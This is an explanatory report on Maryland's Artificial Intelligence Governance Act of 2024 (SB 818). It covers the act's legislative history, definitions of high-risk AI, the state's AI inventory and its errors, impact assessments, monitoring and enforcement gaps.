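# Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024 (SB 818)

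## How the law was passed and which agencies and systems it covers

Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024, which began as Senate Bill 818 (SB 818), governs how state agencies buy and use artificial intelligence (AI). Each agency must list its high-risk AI systems, assess how those systems may affect people, and follow policies from the state's Department of Information Technology (DoIT). Since 1 July 2025, an agency may buy or deploy a new AI system, whether or not it is high-risk, only if the system complies with those policies. The act affects private companies only indirectly, as vendors to the state.

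Legislators had practical reasons for wanting to know where agencies use AI, since a state cannot check unlisted systems for faults. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024), the official estimate of the bill's cost, gives two examples of faulty systems. One is the facial recognition software that police forces use, which has proved unreliable at recognizing people of color, women and young people. The other is hiring software biased against minorities, women and older applicants.

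### From executive order to statute

In January 2024, two days before the General Assembly (Maryland's legislature) opened its annual 90-day session, Governor Wes Moore signed an executive order on AI in state government. He called the day's announcements "the beginning of our work, not the end" and looked forward to legislation, according to FOX 5 DC's *Gov. Wes Moore signs executive order for ethical AI use in Maryland*. The order created the AI Subcabinet, a group of senior state officials, and set principles for agencies. Government Technology lists six: fair treatment, innovation, privacy, safe and secure systems, reliable results, and openness about how a system works and who is accountable for it.

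The bill established the Subcabinet in statute, which a later governor cannot withdraw the way they could an executive order. In *Favorable with Amendments*, Ben Yelin (2024) put this first among the bill's merits. Yelin worked at the University of Maryland Center for Health and Homeland Security, which had studied other states' AI governance for Maryland legislators the previous summer. Yelin told senators that many states had stopped at a task force and that this bill went further.

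Senator Katie Fry Hester, who sponsored SB 818, was Senate chair of a joint committee on cybersecurity, information technology and biotechnology. Hester recalled in the Maryland General Assembly's *Testimony in Support of SB818* (2024) that the committee had held more than 12 hours of hearings on AI between sessions. She introduced the bill on 2 February 2024 with 13 co-sponsors, and Delegate Jazz Lewis introduced its House companion, HB 1271, six days later.

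Few people registered opposition to either bill. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2024) records support for SB 818 from the Maryland Catholic Conference, the consumer group Economic Action Maryland, the Cybersecurity Association of Maryland and the Alliance for Digital Innovation. DoIT, the University System of Maryland, the NAACP and TechNet (2024), a network of technology executives, registered as favorable with amendments. The Department of General Services gave information without taking a side. Five opponents appear across this list and the Maryland General Assembly's separate list for HB 1271, and only one of them filed testimony. Barbara Zektick of Z & C LLC sent the House committee a document titled "SIA Concerns".

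The Senate passed SB 818 45-0 on 15 March. On 4 April the House passed an amended version 136-0 and also passed HB 1271 137-0, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024* (2024). HB 1271 then went to the Senate's Rules Committee and did not advance. The Senate accepted the House's changes to SB 818 on 5 April and passed it again, 45-0. Moore signed it on 9 May as Chapter 496 of the year's laws, and it took effect on 1 July 2024, according to the Maryland General Assembly's official bill history, *Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024* (2024).

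### What amendment changed

Between February and April, legislators changed the bill's definition of "high-risk". The first draft, which the Maryland General Assembly published in February, defined it as an act likely to result in unlawful discrimination, have an unlawful disparate impact on a person or group, or harm an individual's health, safety or well-being. The draft required DoIT to write policies that would ensure no agency's use of AI was high-risk.

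Read literally, this came close to banning AI in any sensitive work. Even a tool that performs well is likely to harm at least one claimant's well-being if it helps process thousands of benefit claims. Yelin, too, read the draft as prohibiting AI in "high risk" situations where it might violate constitutional rights. The draft also contradicted itself, because another clause required agencies to assess the uses that DoIT's policies were supposed to rule out.

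The Senate's version had no such clause. The House added a milder one, now codified in *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-804* (FindLaw, 2025), which requires policies that ensure "adequate guardrails to protect individuals and communities" govern every agency's use of AI. Agencies may therefore use high-risk AI if they meet conditions. The act does not define "adequate", so the strength of the guardrails depends on the policies DoIT writes.

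The scope and the dates moved as well.

| | First draft, February 2024 | Senate version, March 2024 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that agencies must list | All AI | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI | High-risk AI |
| First inventory due | 1 December 2024 | 1 December 2025 | 1 December 2025 |
| First impact assessments due | 1 February 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 31 December 2026 |
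| Rule on new systems begins | 1 July 2025 | 1 January 2025 | 1 July 2025 |
| Overall standard for DoIT's policies | No AI use is high-risk | None | "Adequate guardrails" |

DoIT's deadline for adopting its policies remained 1 December 2024 throughout. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-803* (2025) gives the enacted dates for agencies, and FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-805* (2025) gives those for new systems.

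The act requires agencies to keep a narrower inventory than the first draft did. The State of Maryland's *Legislation* page still describes the inventory as covering "systems that use AI", which was true of the first draft.

Amendments weakened two protections for the public. The first draft required every agency to assess the likely impact of any AI system before using it, but the enacted list of what DoIT's policies must contain does not include these assessments. The draft also required DoIT to notify people harmed by an AI system and guide them on how to opt out. In the enacted law, that duty covers only high-risk AI and applies only after someone alerts DoIT to possible harm.

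### Which systems count

A system counts as AI under the act only if it meets all three parts of the definition in FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-801* (2025). It must be machine-based and, given objectives set by humans, able to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It must use machine and human inputs to perceive those environments and turn the perceptions into models through automated analysis. Finally, it must use those models to formulate options for information or action. Moore's executive order had defined AI in nearly the same words. A spreadsheet that applies a fixed income limit to benefit claims probably falls outside the definition because it doesn't build a model.

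The act also defines "algorithmic decision system" broadly enough to include "decisions on paper". But the term does not appear in any section that imposes duties, so an agency has no obligations under the act for a system that meets only this definition.

High-risk AI is AI that is a risk to individuals or communities, as DoIT defines it in regulations after consulting the Subcabinet. Legislators thus left the outer boundary to DoIT, but they fixed a minimum by naming two kinds of AI that the category always includes:

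- Rights-impacting AI is AI whose output "serves as a basis for decision or action", where that decision or action is significantly likely to affect people's privacy, their civil rights, their civil liberties, equal opportunities or access to critical resources.
- Safety-impacting AI is AI with the potential to affect safety significantly, whether of human life, of well-being or of critical infrastructure.

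In the definition of rights-impacting AI, "significantly" describes how likely an effect must be, so even a modest effect can count. In the safety definition, it describes how large the effect would be, and the potential for such an effect is enough. Because the AI output need only be "a basis" for a decision, a system can be rights-impacting even when a human official makes the final decision and also considers other information.

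The federal Office of Management and Budget (OMB) used both labels in guidance to federal agencies and has since replaced that guidance. The Senate's amendments added the labels to Maryland's bill, along with long lists of examples. Those lists can still be read in the Maryland General Assembly's enrolled text, a copy of the bill that shows every layer of amendment. The list for rights-impacting AI included freedom of speech, voting, housing, credit, health care and "nondeceptive information about goods and services".

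Much of that list also matches an older federal document, the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Hester had submitted slides by Sorelle Friedler, a professor at Haverford College, that quoted the *Blueprint*. The slides were in the same bundle as Yelin's testimony. The overlap makes it hard to say how much of the Senate's wording came from OMB.

The House then cut each list to a single sentence, keeping only the two labels and a few broad headings from the federal material, such as equal opportunities and critical infrastructure. It removed harm to the environment and to strategic assets, both of which the Senate had counted as safety matters. Because the definitions are now in Maryland's own code, OMB's change of guidance does not alter them. But since the statute no longer has the examples, an official who wants to know whether, say, a transport subsidy is a "critical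 resource" must look to DoIT's rules.

### Which agencies count

The act applies to each "unit of State government", which Maryland law defines as an agency or unit of the executive branch (called an "agency" below). It does not cover courts, the legislature or local governments.

The offices of the Attorney General, the Comptroller and the State Treasurer are exempt. Under FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-802* (2025), each had until 1 June 2025 to establish policies on high-risk AI that are "functionally compatible" with DoIT's. They do not have to give DoIT an inventory or meet the act's deadlines for impact assessments. The exemption came late in the bill's passage. The Attorney General's office had told legislative analysts that it expected moderate to significant costs, and the Treasurer and the Comptroller jointly asked the House committee for amendments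 on 28 March 2024. A week later, the House passed its amended version, which exempted all three offices.

The act applies to public universities and colleges as it does to any agency when they use AI in their operations, for example to sort applications for administrative jobs. These institutions are the University System of Maryland, Morgan State University, St. Mary's College of Maryland and Baltimore City Community College. AI that they use solely for research or academic purposes is exempt, even in a partnership with a state agency. Because of the word "solely", a system that is also used in operations is not exempt.

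For academic uses, each institution still had to establish compatible policies on high-risk AI by 1 June 2025, and must report to DoIT every year, starting on 1 September 2025, on the high-risk AI it has procured and deployed for research or academic purposes. The Senate's version would have required universities to adopt compatible policies on the AI in their operations and to report annually to DoIT on the AI they procured and deployed.

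### The AI Subcabinet

The act makes the Subcabinet permanent by writing it into the state code. The Secretary of Information Technology, who runs DoIT, chairs it. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the section, the other members are the secretaries of commerce, general services, labor, and budget and management; the director of the Governor's Office of Homeland Security; the state's chief privacy, data and information security officers; and the governor's senior advisor for responsible AI. The governor may appoint further members from the Executive Council.

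The Subcabinet oversees the inventory, the impact assessments, the monitoring of high-risk AI and agencies' compliance with state policies. DoIT must consult it on policies and regulations, and it decides how often agencies must repeat their assessments. Its members must also support AI innovation across agencies, identify uses for the technology and promote AI knowledge and skills in state government. The Subcabinet is therefore responsible for both encouraging agencies to adopt AI and checking how they use it. Its chair also heads DoIT, which does most of the work the Subcabinet reviews.

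The Subcabinet has no members from outside government. Economic Action Maryland had suggested that it include consumer, civil rights, fair housing and privacy advocates in its discussions. The enacted purpose clause mentions consultation with academic institutions and industries that use AI, but not with advocates. The governor must provide "sufficient resources" for the work. A clause that would have allowed an appropriation of up to $3 million a year appears in the enrolled text but not in the codified section.

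Chapter 496 also gave the Subcabinet two tasks that are not in the state code (Maryland General Assembly, 2024). By 1 December 2024, the Subcabinet had to send the governor and legislators a roadmap for studying AI in state services, from health care to elections. The finished roadmap identifies 12 areas for study, according to Government Technology. By 1 December 2025, the Subcabinet had to report to the governor and legislators on whether it was sufficient to meet the state's AI goals and whether a department or independent agency should replace it.

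### The 2024 cost estimate

The Maryland Department of Legislative Services estimated that the bill would cost the state's general fund about $1.8 million in the first year and $1.9 million a year after that. The estimate was for the Senate's version, before the House moved several deadlines back. Hester told the House committee that the Senate's amendments had "dramatically" lowered the original estimate.

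DoIT accounted for $1.7 million of the first-year figure. Of that, $1.5 million was for outside AI consultants, because state salaries were too low to attract experts as regular staff. The rest would pay mainly for one AI specialist and one graduate student on contract. The Department of General Services needed about $96,000 for a procurement officer. Universities would have additional costs, probably more than $1 million a year in total. The University of Maryland, College Park expected to spend $300,000 a year on specialist staff, while the University of Maryland Global Campus thought its costs could reach millions of dollars.

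Most agencies told the analysts that the bill would have little or no effect on them because they used no AI. Several others lacked the expertise to do the inventories and assessments that the bill assigned to them and planned to rely on DoIT, which was the main reason DoIT would need consultants. The analysts warned that DoIT might have to hire more consultants if many more systems needed assessment than expected. The department's staff did not have the technical knowledge or the familiarity with each agency's systems to verify the replies, so the estimate relied on the agencies' own accounts of how much AI they had.

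## Classifying AI systems and listing them in the state inventory

An agency must decide whether an AI system is high-risk to know which of the act's duties apply. DoIT's rules for that decision are in *The State of Maryland's Responsible AI Policy* (2025). The policy took effect on 23 May 2025, almost six months after the act's 1 December 2024 deadline for such policies.

The delay left agencies less than six weeks to learn the rules before 1 July 2025, when compliance became a condition of buying or deploying a new AI system. The Attorney General, the Comptroller, the Treasurer and the public universities had to establish policies compatible with DoIT's by 1 June, nine days after DoIT's took effect.

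The policy requires each agency to appoint an AI lead and to put every new or modified AI use through DoIT's AI intake process. Its scope is broader than the act's because it defines an "AI system" as any software, sensor or process whose automatic outputs "augment or replace human decision-making", a definition that could cover even a simple benefits spreadsheet.

### The intake ticket

An agency starts the process by sending DoIT a ticket. DoIT explains what to put in it in *The State of Maryland's Responsible AI Policy Implementation Guidance* (2025). The agency confirms that its proposal involves AI and that it has read the policy, the guidance and DoIT's "governance cards", which give advice on common uses. It attaches any relevant documents and then describes:

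- the problem that the AI would address
- the value to the agency, such as lower costs or shorter waits
- how the agency will measure success
- any studies, tools or existing products it considered
- the risk level that it thinks applies.

DoIT's sample ticket is for a chatbot on an agency's public website. Its targets include answering at least 90% of common questions correctly and cutting calls and emails by 30% within six months. DoIT suggests that staff use Gemini, Google's AI model, to draft the ticket from their notes. On a newer page, *Request Software or Technology*, DoIT asks agencies to email their request first and then sends them a form with more questions.

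### The four risk levels

| Risk level | Safeguards | DoIT's example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | None would be enough, so agencies may not use the system | Facial recognition that tracks residents' every movement in real time, without oversight or legal authority |
| High | Impact assessment before deployment, measures against risks such as bias, continued monitoring, and human oversight of critical decisions | A tool that decides who qualifies for Medicaid or housing assistance |
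| Limited | Openness about the use of AI, and basic tests of fairness and accuracy | A chatbot that answers common questions about an agency's services |
| Minimal | Standard IT and security review | An email spam filter |

The policy also prohibits specific uses, including social scoring, covert live biometric identification and emotion analysis. The ban on emotion analysis covers only "computer vision techniques", so it probably does not apply to text analysis. In StateTech's *Q&A* (2025), Lauren Maffeo, an AI program manager at DoIT, says a colleague uses Gemini for a related purpose, measuring dissatisfaction in raw data.

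DoIT's guidance describes unacceptable systems as "banned entirely", but the policy allows exceptions for systems already in use. If a system becomes an unacceptable risk, the agency must stop using it unless its head grants an exception after a thorough review and informs the AI Subcabinet. An agency can also keep a service running if a sudden stop would seriously disrupt it. In that case, the agency must give DoIT a plan to fix the problem, notify the people affected and let them opt out.

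To choose a level, an agency looks first at its data and then at the system's likely effect on people. Maryland has four levels of data sensitivity:

- Level 1 is public information.
- Level 2 is for internal use, such as draft budgets.
- Level 3 is confidential and includes personal, health, financial and student records.
- Level 4 is restricted and includes criminal justice records and federal tax information.

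The policy classifies any system that uses Level 3 or Level 4 data as high-risk, and DoIT's guidance does the same. Under a literal reading of the policy, even a note-taking tool is high-risk if it transcribes a meeting about a patient's care. DoIT seems to take a lighter approach in practice. When software it has already approved gains AI features, DoIT offers agencies that handle personal information a meeting with its AI team and does not mention an impact assessment.

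Sensitive data can raise a system's rating, but using public data does not guarantee a low rating, because harm can also come from how people act on the output. DoIT's example is a system that predicts crime hotspots from public data and directs police to them. Crime records partly reflect where police have patrolled, so the system may send more officers to neighborhoods they already watch closely. Those officers then record more offenses there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction.

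An agency that is still unsure should consult DoIT or "default to the higher risk category".

### How an agency can rate a system too low

The agency proposes the first rating itself, and it could make mistakes because DoIT's descriptions of the risk levels overlap. The guidance describes limited-risk systems as ones that leave critical decisions to humans, but high-risk systems include those that merely influence such decisions. A tool that ranks housing applicants for a caseworker fits both descriptions. Under the act, a system can be rights-impacting even if its output is only one basis for a human's decision, so an official who relied on the limited-risk description would misclassify the tool.

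DoIT's sample ticket shows how a rating can depend too much on data. The ticket is for a chatbot that would answer questions and help people schedule appointments or access records. It rates the chatbot as limited risk, and the only reason given is that the chatbot uses Level 1 and Level 2 data. But a person's records could well be confidential. If they are, and the chatbot can open them, it uses Level 3 data and is high-risk under the policy.

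DoIT checks each proposal against the same four levels. It can catch a rating that conflicts with the agency's description, such as a "limited" label on a tool that decides who gets benefits. It can also require a small trial or extra privacy measures before it approves a system. But DoIT has to rely on what the agency reports and moves low-risk proposals through faster, so a system that the agency has rated too low may get less scrutiny than it needs.

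Some uses never reach DoIT. Agencies can use AI features that vendors add to approved software if they follow the policy. This seems to conflict with the policy's rule that modified uses must go through intake. Employees may also be using AI tools that nobody has approved. The state's published list of AI uses includes a DoIT plan to count employees with public ChatGPT accounts and a similar audit by the Department of the Environment.

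### A policy without regulations

The act, as published by FindLaw, defines high-risk AI by reference to "regulations adopted by the Department", and a policy is not a regulation. DoIT's regulations belong in Title 14, Subtitle 33 of the state's regulatory code, according to Justia's *Code of Maryland Regulations, Chapter 14.33.01*. DoIT does not appear to have adopted any regulations on AI.

Maryland agencies must publish proposed and final regulations in the Maryland Register, which comes out every two weeks. Its *Cumulative Table of COMAR Regulations Adopted, Amended, or Repealed* lists nothing under DoIT's subtitle between October 2024 and 6 February 2026. The Maryland Register (2026) listed no pending DoIT proposals on 26 June, and the table of contents of the Maryland Register (2026) for 4 September lists no DoIT regulation. These records would not show a regulation that DoIT adopted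 in the spring of 2026 or proposed after early September.

The act itself classifies rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI as high-risk, even without regulations. Whether any other system is high-risk depends on the policy. For example, an agency might argue that it need not report a system that is high-risk only because it uses Level 3 data. The policy still binds agencies when they buy or deploy new systems.

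The public also has less say over a policy than over a regulation. People can comment on a proposed regulation before an agency adopts it, and they can challenge its validity in court. DoIT can change its policy without publishing a proposal in the Register. That makes it easier to keep up with the technology, which is why DoIT calls its guidance "living". But DoIT could also narrow what counts as high-risk, down to the act's minimum, without asking the public. The same gap affects impact assessments, which the act also defines by reference to regulations.

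### What agencies must report and DoIT must publish

Each agency had to give DoIT an inventory of its high-risk AI systems by 1 December 2025, and must update it "regularly thereafter". The deadline is unchanged in the 2026 text on Counsel Stack's *Maryland Statutes § 3.5-803*. The act requires seven items of information for each system, and the state has published some of this information on two web pages, *Maryland AI Use Cases* and *Systems and Software in Use*.

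| What agencies must report | Where the state publishes it |
|---|---|
| Name of the system | Both lists |
| Vendor, if there is one | Companion list |
| Capabilities | Companion list |
| Purpose and intended uses | Use-case list |
| Whether the system had an impact assessment before deployment | Neither |
| Whether the system makes high-risk decisions itself or supports them | Neither |
| Summary of the latest impact assessment | Neither |

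The act requires DoIT to publish "an aggregated statewide inventory" on its website but does not specify whether this means all seven items for every system or only a summary. One clause favors the fuller reading. It bars DoIT from publishing inventory information about the safety and security of state systems if publication would probably compromise a system. Legislators would have had less need for this exception if DoIT could already leave out whatever it chose. The governor, legislators and law enforcement can still ask for the withheld information.

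The missing items do not prove that anyone broke the law. Agencies may have reported all seven items to DoIT, and DoIT may have reasonably decided that "aggregated" allows a shorter public version. An agency that answered "no" on impact assessments would not have breached the act's deadlines either, because they fall after the first inventory.

### What the published list contains

In May 2026, the use-case list had 132 entries covering 51 agencies. It had 52 agency headings because the Department of Emergency Management appeared twice under different names. In 2024, by contrast, most agencies told legislative analysts that they used no AI.

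Most entries are for tools that help staff write, search, summarize or transcribe. Twenty-three of them have the same one-sentence description, about using Gemini for "general productivity enhancement". According to Maffeo, DoIT made Gemini available in March 2025 to any agency whose chief information officer chose to turn it on. StateTech reported that 59 agencies were using it by November, but only about 35 have a Gemini entry on the list. Unless the two counts are based on different definitions of an agency, the list is incomplete even for one of the state's most common AI tools.

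Other entries do not belong on a list of AI uses. One from the Department of Health is about a user who wants to turn off Gmail's AI features, and one from the Department of Budget and Management is about a user who wants to know what data Gemini may handle. About half of the entries describe what someone "intends" to do, although under the policy agencies should list a use only once it is live. DoIT may have copied requests from its intake system into the inventory without checking which ones had led to a working tool.

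Many titles also seem to belong to other entries. For example, the Accountability and Implementation Board uses Zoom's AI assistant to transcribe public meetings, but its entry is titled "Predictive Healthcare Analytics". That title would suit software that a veterans' home plans to use. Several of the most sensitive systems are listed under the wrong titles in this way.

| System and agency | Title on the list | Entry with a title that would fit |
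|---|---|---|
| Complaint intake tool, Commission on Civil Rights | "Data Analytics Assistant" | "Case Intake Automation", on the Department of Aging's entry for Gemini |
| FirstTouchAI, Department of Human Services | "Generative Research Assistant" | "Client Interaction Reporting", on DoIT's entry for Amazon Bedrock |
| ScanWriter, Office of the State Prosecutor | "AI Productivity Tool" | "Financial Fraud Analysis", on DoIT's entry for Claude |
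| JusticeText, Office of the Public Defender | "AI Productivity Tool" | "Legal Evidence Transcription", on DoIT's entry for Hyperscience |
| Hospice Dynamix, Department of Veterans and Military Families | "Marketing Content Generator" | "Predictive Healthcare Analytics", on the Accountability and Implementation Board's entry for Zoom |

The most likely cause is a spreadsheet error that moved the column of titles but not the other columns. It would be easy to fix, but until then anyone who scans the titles for high-risk systems will look at the wrong entries.

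Agencies missing from the inventory include the State Police, the Department of Labor, the Department of Juvenile Services and the public universities. The inventory contains no explanation for any agency's absence. Governing reported that Maryland had won more than $2.6 million in grants for AI tools to make public benefits easier to access, for projects that the Departments of Labor and Human Services would lead. Labor's project may not have been live by May 2026. The State Police may have no AI, may have failed to report it, or may have systems that DoIT withheld for security reasons.

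### Entries that may be high-risk

The Commission on Civil Rights plans to use AI in handling discrimination complaints. The state gives the tool's vendor as "TBD" and, on the companion list, describes its work as "intake, classification, and processing". If the tool only files incoming complaints, the risk may be small. If it influences which complaints staff investigate first, a mistake could delay or weaken someone's claim, and the tool would probably be rights-impacting. The public cannot tell whether the tool has that influence, or whether it was in use by May 2026.

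The Department of Human Services intends to use FirstTouchAI to write up caseworkers' dealings with clients, which it presents as a way to reduce paperwork. But if a caseworker later relies on a write-up to decide on a client's benefits, an error in it could affect the decision. The list does not show whether caseworkers must check each write-up.

The State Prosecutor uses ScanWriter in fraud investigations. According to the use-case list, the software analyzes thousands of documents "to reveal unusual financial transactions". The companion list describes it only as a tool that turns paper documents and digital files into spreadsheets. If ScanWriter flags transactions, its output could become a reason to investigate someone. If it only copies figures for an investigator to study, it is less likely to be rights-impacting, but the policy's data rule would still make it high-risk because it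 handles financial records.

Readers need both lists to understand a system like Hospice Dynamix. The Department of Veterans and Military Families' inventory entry for the software mentions only "financial and operational data". The companion list adds that the software connects to electronic health records and predicts how long patients will stay. Health records are Level 3 data, so the system would be high-risk under the policy if the veterans' home connects it to those records.

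One system that may be high-risk appears only on the companion list. It classifies and analyzes documents that people submit when they apply for benefits. Its vendor is also listed as "TBD", and because the companion list does not name agencies, the public cannot tell which agency is responsible for the system.

### DoIT's case for a broad list

DoIT states on its *AI Inventory* page that SB 818 requires an inventory of every kind of AI use, from automated note-taking to custom systems. The enacted law only requires agencies to list high-risk AI, so DoIT has chosen to do more than the law requires. DoIT argues that a single list, drawing on the state's software inventory and the intake process, ensures that the state documents every AI system and assesses its risk.

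A broad list lets agencies see what others already use and avoid paying for the same thing twice. If a minimal-risk tool malfunctions, DoIT will know that it exists and can reconsider its rating. The list also protects against mistakes in classification. If agencies reported only the systems they had rated as high-risk, any they had rated too low would be missing, and nobody outside government could question those ratings.

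That works only if readers can see the ratings, and neither list includes them. The act was written on the assumption that every system in the inventory would be high-risk, so risk level is not one of the seven items. Once DoIT added everyday tools, the public could no longer tell which of the 132 entries the act required.

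## Assessing high-risk systems and checking that agencies comply

An agency that wants to use a high-risk system must also send DoIT an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and a Privacy Impact Assessment. DoIT then reviews the proposal in depth, and the agency must show that it has strong safeguards. To speed up the review, DoIT lets agencies complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment as part of their intake request.

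### What an assessment has to cover

DoIT does not appear to have published the assessment form, and its guidance contains none of the questions. The act does not specify what an assessment must contain either. The Senate's version defined an impact assessment as "a documented risk-based evaluation" of a system. The House changed this to an assessment made under DoIT's regulations, according to the Maryland General Assembly's enrolled text, but DoIT does not seem to have adopted any such regulations.

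An agency would have a weak argument that it cannot yet carry out an assessment as the act defines one, because accepting that argument would let DoIT suspend a statutory deadline by not writing regulations. The more practical problem is that the act sets no minimum content for an assessment. DoIT could reject a one-page checklist labeled an impact assessment, but an outsider would have no published standard to judge it by.

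DoIT's guidance gives some idea of what to assess. It tells agencies to evaluate bias, security weaknesses and reliability. DoIT also wants their safeguards to match the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. For a tool that screens benefit claims, an agency would need to work out how a wrong result could hurt an applicant, measure how often the tool makes mistakes, reduce those mistakes, and keep checking after launch.

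DoIT gives bias testing as an example of how to reduce risk, but it doesn't specify a method or a passing score. Whether a tool passes can depend on the method. For example, a tool might approve the same share of older and younger applicants but wrongly reject eligible older people twice as often. It would pass a test that compares approval rates but fail one that compares wrongful rejection rates.

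Critical decisions also need human oversight, which might mean that a caseworker has to confirm each refusal. The guidance does not specify how much time or information the caseworker needs, so an agency might claim to have oversight even if staff accept every recommendation without reading it. The state has a firmer rule for commercial generative AI. Guidance from May 2025 bars executive-branch staff from using it to make sensitive decisions about benefits, hiring or legal investigations, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's chapter in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

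After its review, DoIT may approve a high-risk system with conditions, such as a trial before full use or continuous monitoring. DoIT advises agencies to start intake while they are still considering a purchase. Starting then helps agencies obtain the required technical documents, such as a description of a product's AI model, because a vendor has more reason to cooperate before it wins the contract.

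### When agencies must assess a system

The act's deadline for a first impact assessment of a high-risk system depends on when the agency bought the system. According to FindLaw's text, agencies have until 31 December 2026 to assess systems bought on or after 1 February 2026. They have until 1 July 2027 to assess systems bought earlier, although these have had longer to affect people.

DoIT's policy is stricter for new systems, because it requires an assessment before deployment. Since 1 July 2025, the act's rule on new systems has given that requirement legal force, so an agency that launches a new high-risk system without an assessment violates both the policy and the act, even if it completes the assessment by 31 December. In effect, DoIT has restored for high-risk AI the pre-deployment assessments that legislators dropped from the bill.

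The policy also covers systems that the statutory dates miss. The act's last deadline for a first assessment is December 2026, so it sets none for a system bought in 2027. The dates also apply only to systems that an agency "procured", which may exclude software that the state builds itself. For example, DoIT has built a chatbot for SUN Bucks, a summer food benefit for children. Bell, Maffeo and Mo reported in *Briefing on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that it had about 17,000 users between June 2025 and February 2026. The chatbot may not be high-risk, but a tool that decided who received the benefit would be, even if the state built it.

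Agencies must also repeat their assessments. The act, in FindLaw's text, lets the AI Subcabinet decide how often, and DoIT's guidance calls for a new assessment at least once a year. This duty covers every agency that "employs" high-risk AI, so it applies to systems built in-house too.

### An invented example: two benefits tools

A hypothetical agency has two tools that estimate whether applicants qualify for a benefit. The agency bought one in 2023 and has used it ever since. It bought the other in March 2026 and launched it on 1 September 2026. Both tools use applicants' financial records and influence decisions about benefits, so both are high-risk.

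| Step | Tool bought in March 2026 | Tool bought in 2023 | What a reviewer should find on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Early 2026, before the purchase | Only if the agency changes how it uses the tool | Intake ticket, proposed risk level and DoIT's reply |
| Privacy assessment | Before DoIT's approval | No date in DoIT's policy, unless a change sends the tool through intake | Privacy Impact Assessment |
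| First impact assessment | Before 1 September 2026 under the policy; by 31 December 2026 under the act | By 1 July 2027 | Dated Algorithmic Impact Assessment and results of bias tests |
| Approval | Before launch | Only if the tool goes through intake | DoIT's decision and any conditions |
| Inventory | Once the tool is in use | By 1 December 2025 | Entry with the act's seven items |
| Monitoring | From 1 September 2026 | Already under way | Accuracy figures, sampled decisions, error logs and complaints |
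| Next assessment | Within a year of the first | Within a year of the first | Updated Algorithmic Impact Assessment |

A reviewer who visits in December 2026 should check the date on the newer tool's assessment. If the agency finished the assessment in October, it met the act's deadline but broke the deployment rule, because it had already been using the tool for a month. If the agency had bought the tool but not yet launched it, it would still have to finish the assessment by 31 December, because that deadline depends on the date of purchase.

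The older tool may have no assessment, although it has influenced decisions for about three years. DoIT's guidance on yearly assessments makes no exception for older systems, so a strict reviewer might expect the agency to have done one already. The agency would probably reply that the act gives it until July 2027.

The reviewer should also compare DoIT's conditions with what the agency has done. If DoIT required caseworkers to confirm every refusal, the agency should have a record of their decisions. If no caseworker ever disagreed with the tool, the reviewer has reason to ask how carefully they checked the refusals.

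### Monitoring after launch

Under DoIT's policy, each agency monitors its own high-risk systems. The first draft of the bill would have required DoIT to monitor certain systems itself. An agency usually knows more than DoIT about the service, but it also has more reason to overlook problems with a tool it chose.

DoIT's guidance recommends that agencies track accuracy, because a tool can become less reliable as the data it receives changes. It also recommends that they check samples of decisions for bias, review error logs, and give employees and the public a way to report problems. An internal team can do the audits, but DoIT suggests an outside auditor or an ethics board for some cases.

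If an audit finds bias, the agency should correct it. In DoIT's example, a recruiting tool gives women lower scores, and the agency could fix it by adjusting the model or adding a step that makes the criteria gender-neutral. The agency should also have a plan to intervene immediately if there is a serious problem, such as a biased decision or a breach of privacy, and to turn the system off if necessary. DoIT's policy also requires agencies to report incidents to the state.

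### When a system may have harmed someone

The act requires DoIT to have a procedure for handling alerts that high-risk AI may have harmed a person or group. According to FindLaw's text, DoIT must notify anyone "determined to have been negatively impacted" and give them guidance on "available options to opt out". The act does not specify who makes that determination, by what standard or how quickly.

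The act requires DoIT to notify affected people, but neither DoIT's guidance nor the policy repeats that requirement. Under the guidance, the agency notifies DoIT and then guides the affected people itself, with DoIT's help "as needed". The agency responsible for a mistake may therefore also be the one that explains it to the people it harmed.

This protection is much weaker than a right to appeal, which would let people challenge a decision before someone with the power to change it. If a faulty tool led an agency to refuse an eligible applicant, opting out might get a human to handle the next claim, but it would not reverse the refusal or pay the missed benefits. The applicant could still appeal through the benefit program if it has its own process, as Medicaid does. But the act doesn't require the agency to tell applicants that it used AI. DoIT's duty begins only when someone alerts it,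 which applicants are unlikely to do if they don't know AI was used.

Legislators wrote in the bill's preamble that those who deploy automated systems should tell people about them, explain the outcomes clearly and consider human alternatives. But the preamble creates no duties, and the act's operative sections give individuals no right to any of these protections.

### Who can make an agency comply

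The act's codified sections do not penalize agencies for missing deadlines, require independent audits or give residents a right to sue. People may still have claims under other laws, such as anti-discrimination laws.

The deployment rule is the strongest tool for making agencies comply, backed by the Secretary of Information Technology's general duty to enforce the state's IT policies. The rule works best when an agency asks for approval. It does little about systems that never went through intake or were already in use before July 2025.

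The Secretary of Information Technology chairs the AI Subcabinet, which oversees assessments and compliance, so an official who reported that agencies were ignoring the act would also be reporting a failure of their own department. The Subcabinet's report on its own sufficiency was due on 1 December 2025. That report, the Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Sufficiency of the Governor’s Artificial Intelligence Subcabinet and Evaluation of Potential Transition* (2025), is a short letter that Secretary Katie Savage signed on 2 December.

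Savage wrote that the Subcabinet's structure was "sufficient and effective." She advised against turning the Subcabinet into a department or independent unit, arguing that it benefits from DoIT's technical experts, security systems and purchasing authority. She planned more working groups and more advice from outside experts for 2026.

The argument about expertise is reasonable, but the letter offers little evidence that the Subcabinet oversees agencies effectively. It does not give the number of agencies that had submitted inventories, the number of high-risk systems or the number of completed assessments. The inventories had been due only the day before, so some of these figures may not have existed yet.

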